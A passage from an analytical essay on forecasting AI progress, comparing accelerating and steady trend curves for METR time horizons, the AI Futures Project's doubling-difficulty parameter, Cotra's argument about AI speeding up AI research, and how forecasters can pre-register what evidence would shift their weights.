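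Both methods weight the curves by their success on existing data, but the curves disagree mostly about later years. In the four-year example of a kink with 40 measurements, the kink's expected AIC lead of one point gives it 62 percent of the weight and the parabola 38 percent. Those weights would be the same whether the forecast was for one month ahead, when the curves nearly agree, or two years ahead, when one forecast is 5.6 times the other. Scoring forecasts at a longer horizon helps, but a short record provides few of them to score. Weighting also cannot add a shape missing from the candidates, so a mixture of Epoch AI's eight curves would give a plateau zero probability.

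### Causes, inputs and mechanisms

When two curves fit almost equally well, even modest outside evidence can determine the forecast. If they have the same number of parameters, an AIC difference of 1 changes the odds between them by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 1.65. A forecaster who had good reason to think smooth acceleration twice as likely as a break before seeing the series would still slightly favour it, at about 1.2 to 1, if the break's AIC were 1 lower. That reason has to come from outside the series, because otherwise the forecaster would be counting the same bend twice.

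A possible cause is most informative when someone names it and its date before looking at the series. Suppose the estimated break in a four-year record falls within three months after the named event. Chance alone would produce this once in 16 tries. If a real effect would always appear within those three months, the match makes the odds that the event mattered 16 times higher.

An analyst may instead find the break first and then search the news for a cause. If a field produces four plausible causes a year at random times, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one falls in the three months before any given date. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds of a break by at most 1.6. Most explanations of AI's speed-up in 2024 were found this way, so even one that sounds convincing justifies only a small change in the weights.

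Timing can still rule out a cause. In a forum comment, Popst argues that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before AI started helping researchers write code, so AI coding help cannot explain the speed-up. The date when AI became helpful is based partly on anecdotes, but it would have to be wrong by more than a year for the explanation to work.

If an input changed before growth sped up, it can also help indicate how long the faster growth will last. Todd considers four explanations for Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's old trend: a fluke, one unusually large training run, general skill at long tasks, and more productive researchers. Only the last two could make later progress faster. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. This evidence, which the ability scores alone could not provide, favours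 the explanation of one large training run.

### How much easier each doubling gets

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, show how much can depend on the assumed shape of a trend. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding, will arrive. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons to a length the forecaster considers sufficient, and adjusts for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with research.

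One parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, sets how hard each doubling of the horizon is relative to the last. When it is 1, every doubling takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. When it is below 1, each doubling takes a smaller increase than the one before. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the parameter equals 2^(−B) in the hyperbolic formula, which is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one.

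The next table is based on such steady growth, with a first doubling that takes four months. Ten doublings would raise a 40-hour horizon to about 20 working years.

| Parameter | Ten doublings take | Infinite horizon after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 50 months | Never |
| 1 | 40 months | Never |
| 0.95 | 32 months | 80 months |
| 0.92 | 28 months | 50 months |
| 0.85 | 21 months | 27 months |

After the first year, a parameter of 0.92 gives a horizon 22 percent longer than a parameter of 1 does. That difference is well within the error of a single measurement.

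The effect can be larger in the full model, because later dates also fall in years when computing power grows more slowly. With the default settings, raising the parameter from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence (an AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work) from July 2034 to after 2045. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the parameter can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

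The forecast also depends on the trend's slope. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, found that assuming a purely exponential trend delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Combining that assumption with the recent four-month doubling time brought the date back to 2030. A forecaster who treats the recent pace as a lasting break can therefore come close to the accelerating forecast without assuming further acceleration.

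### Must the horizon become infinite?

The data cannot determine the parameter, so the AI Futures Project argues for a value below 1 mainly because an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog describes a toy model of this idea. An AI starts a task ahead of a person because it knows more, but the person gains more from each extra hour. The horizon is the point where the person catches up:

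horizon = the AI's head start / the person's extra gain per hour

With a head start of 10 points and an extra gain of 1 point an hour, the horizon is 10 hours. If the extra gain falls to 0.1, the horizon is 100 hours, and at zero the person never catches up. If the extra gain shrinks by the same amount every year, the horizon rises along a hyperbola and becomes infinite when the extra gain reaches zero. If the extra gain halves every year, the horizon doubles every year but stays finite. The toy model therefore shows how an infinite horizon could arise, but only if AI reduces the person's extra gain all the way to zero.

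In another comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a critic objects that even a superintelligence would be a finite system, so its horizon might rise from 10 years to 10,000 but would never be infinite. For example, if every hour of work carries a 1 percent chance of an error the AI cannot undo, its success rate falls to half after 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but only a rate of zero makes it infinite. The objection works well against METR's measure, which records whether the AI completes the task, but less well against a comparison with people, who also make errors they cannot undo on long projects.

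A commenter on Todd's article doubts that skills carry over from shorter tasks to longer ones. Junior programmers who handle several weeks of work well are not necessarily as good as senior ones at guiding a project for years. If longer tasks keep requiring new skills, successive doublings of task length need not get easier.

The infinite-horizon argument is little help in forecasting the next few years, even for a forecaster who accepts it, because a trend can stay almost exponential for a long time and bend only near the end. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter, and proposes a model that does not use horizons and has 8 parameters instead of 33. The model's median date for automating 99 percent of AI research is late 2032. He would like to test the model on earlier data, but there is little available because automation was minimal before 2025.

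The AI Futures Project has also looked for measures that depend less on the parameter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added one method based on revenue and another based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with a doubling time of five months, and set the target for the Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

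Each forecaster then weighted the three methods by judgment. This is a sensible alternative to Akaike weights when the methods use different data and have no common score. The methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But all three feed into the same model of effective compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

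### Cotra's case for compounding

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, seemed to be the missing evidence of feedback. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

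Her argument starts with how much faster researchers must have become:

1. Ability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. Compute growth did not speed up, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If they originally supplied half of the progress, they must now improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be 4 to 9 times as fast.
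3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace after several months therefore takes more, perhaps a tenfold speed-up.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to her estimate. These reports are weak support because, as Todd notes, programmers in a METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The second step is also disputable. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain in productivity. If so, a tenfold gain would multiply the pace by only about 1.5.

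The compounding comes next. Better models speed up researchers further, and faster researchers build better models sooner. Whether this loop outruns the growing difficulty of new ideas depends on two exponents. In the formula that Kwa uses, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to

L^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

L is research labour, C is computing power and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the simple case where computing power is fixed, AI does the research and its labour rises in proportion to S, the growth rate is proportional to S^(α−β). Growth is hyperbolic if α is larger than β, but if α is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* states the condition for hyperbolic growth as r > 1, where r is the return to software research and equals α/β in this simple case.

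If the exponents on labour and computing power add up to 1, Cotra's assumption that the two matter equally makes α about 0.5. Kwa's educated guesses put α between about 0.1 and 0.35 and β between 0.3 and 1. With Kwa's values, the loop almost never sustains itself on labour alone, but with α at 0.5 it does whenever β is below 0.5. We can't infer β from a doubling in the pace of progress, because the pace can double once and then slow down as ideas run short.

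The AI Futures Project's original model for *AI 2027* mistakenly assumed that AI which permanently doubled research productivity would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. Correcting this error and lowering the estimate of how much early AI would help moved the forecast about two years later. In the corrected model's median case, if only AI's research judgment improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the previous one. Doublings got faster in 38 percent of simulations.

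In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the loop into three links and uses METR's findings to reassess each. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he expected. He changed his mind less about how far extra labour can replace computing power, because a twofold speed-up does not test whether a shortage of computing power would stop progress at several times today's pace. He also thinks a given research effort now produces somewhat more progress. He concludes that the loop could still go either way.

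Davidson's reading fits the evidence better than a forecast of superintelligence within a year does. The findings justify giving accelerating curves more weight, but they mostly concern the link from better AI to more labour, and growth compounds only if all three links hold.

### Deciding in advance what would change the weights

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how badly a set of weighted scenarios can miss. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred a speedup of 1.7 times from METR's report.

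They then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. These gave a median of February 2027 for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the forecast later, because many of the simulations that were fast enough in November accelerated too sharply. Filtering is a reasonable way to update, but when an observation falls in the most extreme 4 percent, the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered this and could not settle on an explanation.

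A forecaster can prepare for such surprises by writing down what each curve predicts, with its error, before the measurement arrives. The odds between two curves should then be multiplied by the ratio of the probability densities they gave to the result. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and assumes a total forecast error of 0.5 log units. The last column shows how much the odds shift from a steady pace towards each curve if the measurement exactly matches that curve's forecast.

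| Curve | Horizon in November 2027 | Shift in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to 7 months | 131 hours | 12 |
| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 403 hours | 1 |
| Each doubling 8 percent shorter | 527 hours | 1.2 |
| Each doubling 15 percent shorter | 769 hours | 2.3 |

One measurement a year from now would test a slowdown well but mild acceleration very poorly. Stronger claims are easier to test. For example, if Anthropic's pace rose exponentially from 29 AECI points a year to 58 over the next twelve months, its best score would gain 42 points, instead of 29 at a constant pace. With a total error of 5 points, a result matching either forecast would shift the odds toward that forecast by a factor of about 27.

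Confidence in a prediction should also fall gradually as time passes without it coming true. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected growth in reinforcement learning to run into limits, and thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not. If that meant a 60 percent chance, spread evenly over two years, then after eleven months without a slowdown, the chance of one in the remaining thirteen months should have fallen to about 45 percent.

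Todd published a list of things to watch, including the next models' ECI scores, Anthropic's revenue and the price of computing power. Kokotajlo's list included some thresholds. For example, he would count a fourfold rise in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for earlier dates and a twofold or smaller rise as evidence for later ones. The thresholds make his list harder to reinterpret afterwards, but neither list specifies how far each result should move the forecast.

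The forecaster also needs to choose in advance which data series will decide the question. Naam would judge forecasts by AI's work inside companies, where the horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. Someone who relies on METR's benchmark could reach the opposite conclusion in the same month. The series must also continue long enough to settle the question. Kokotajlo worries that long tasks will become so expensive to build and time that METR will have almost stopped measuring horizons by 2027, just when a steady trend and one heading for infinity would begin to diverge.
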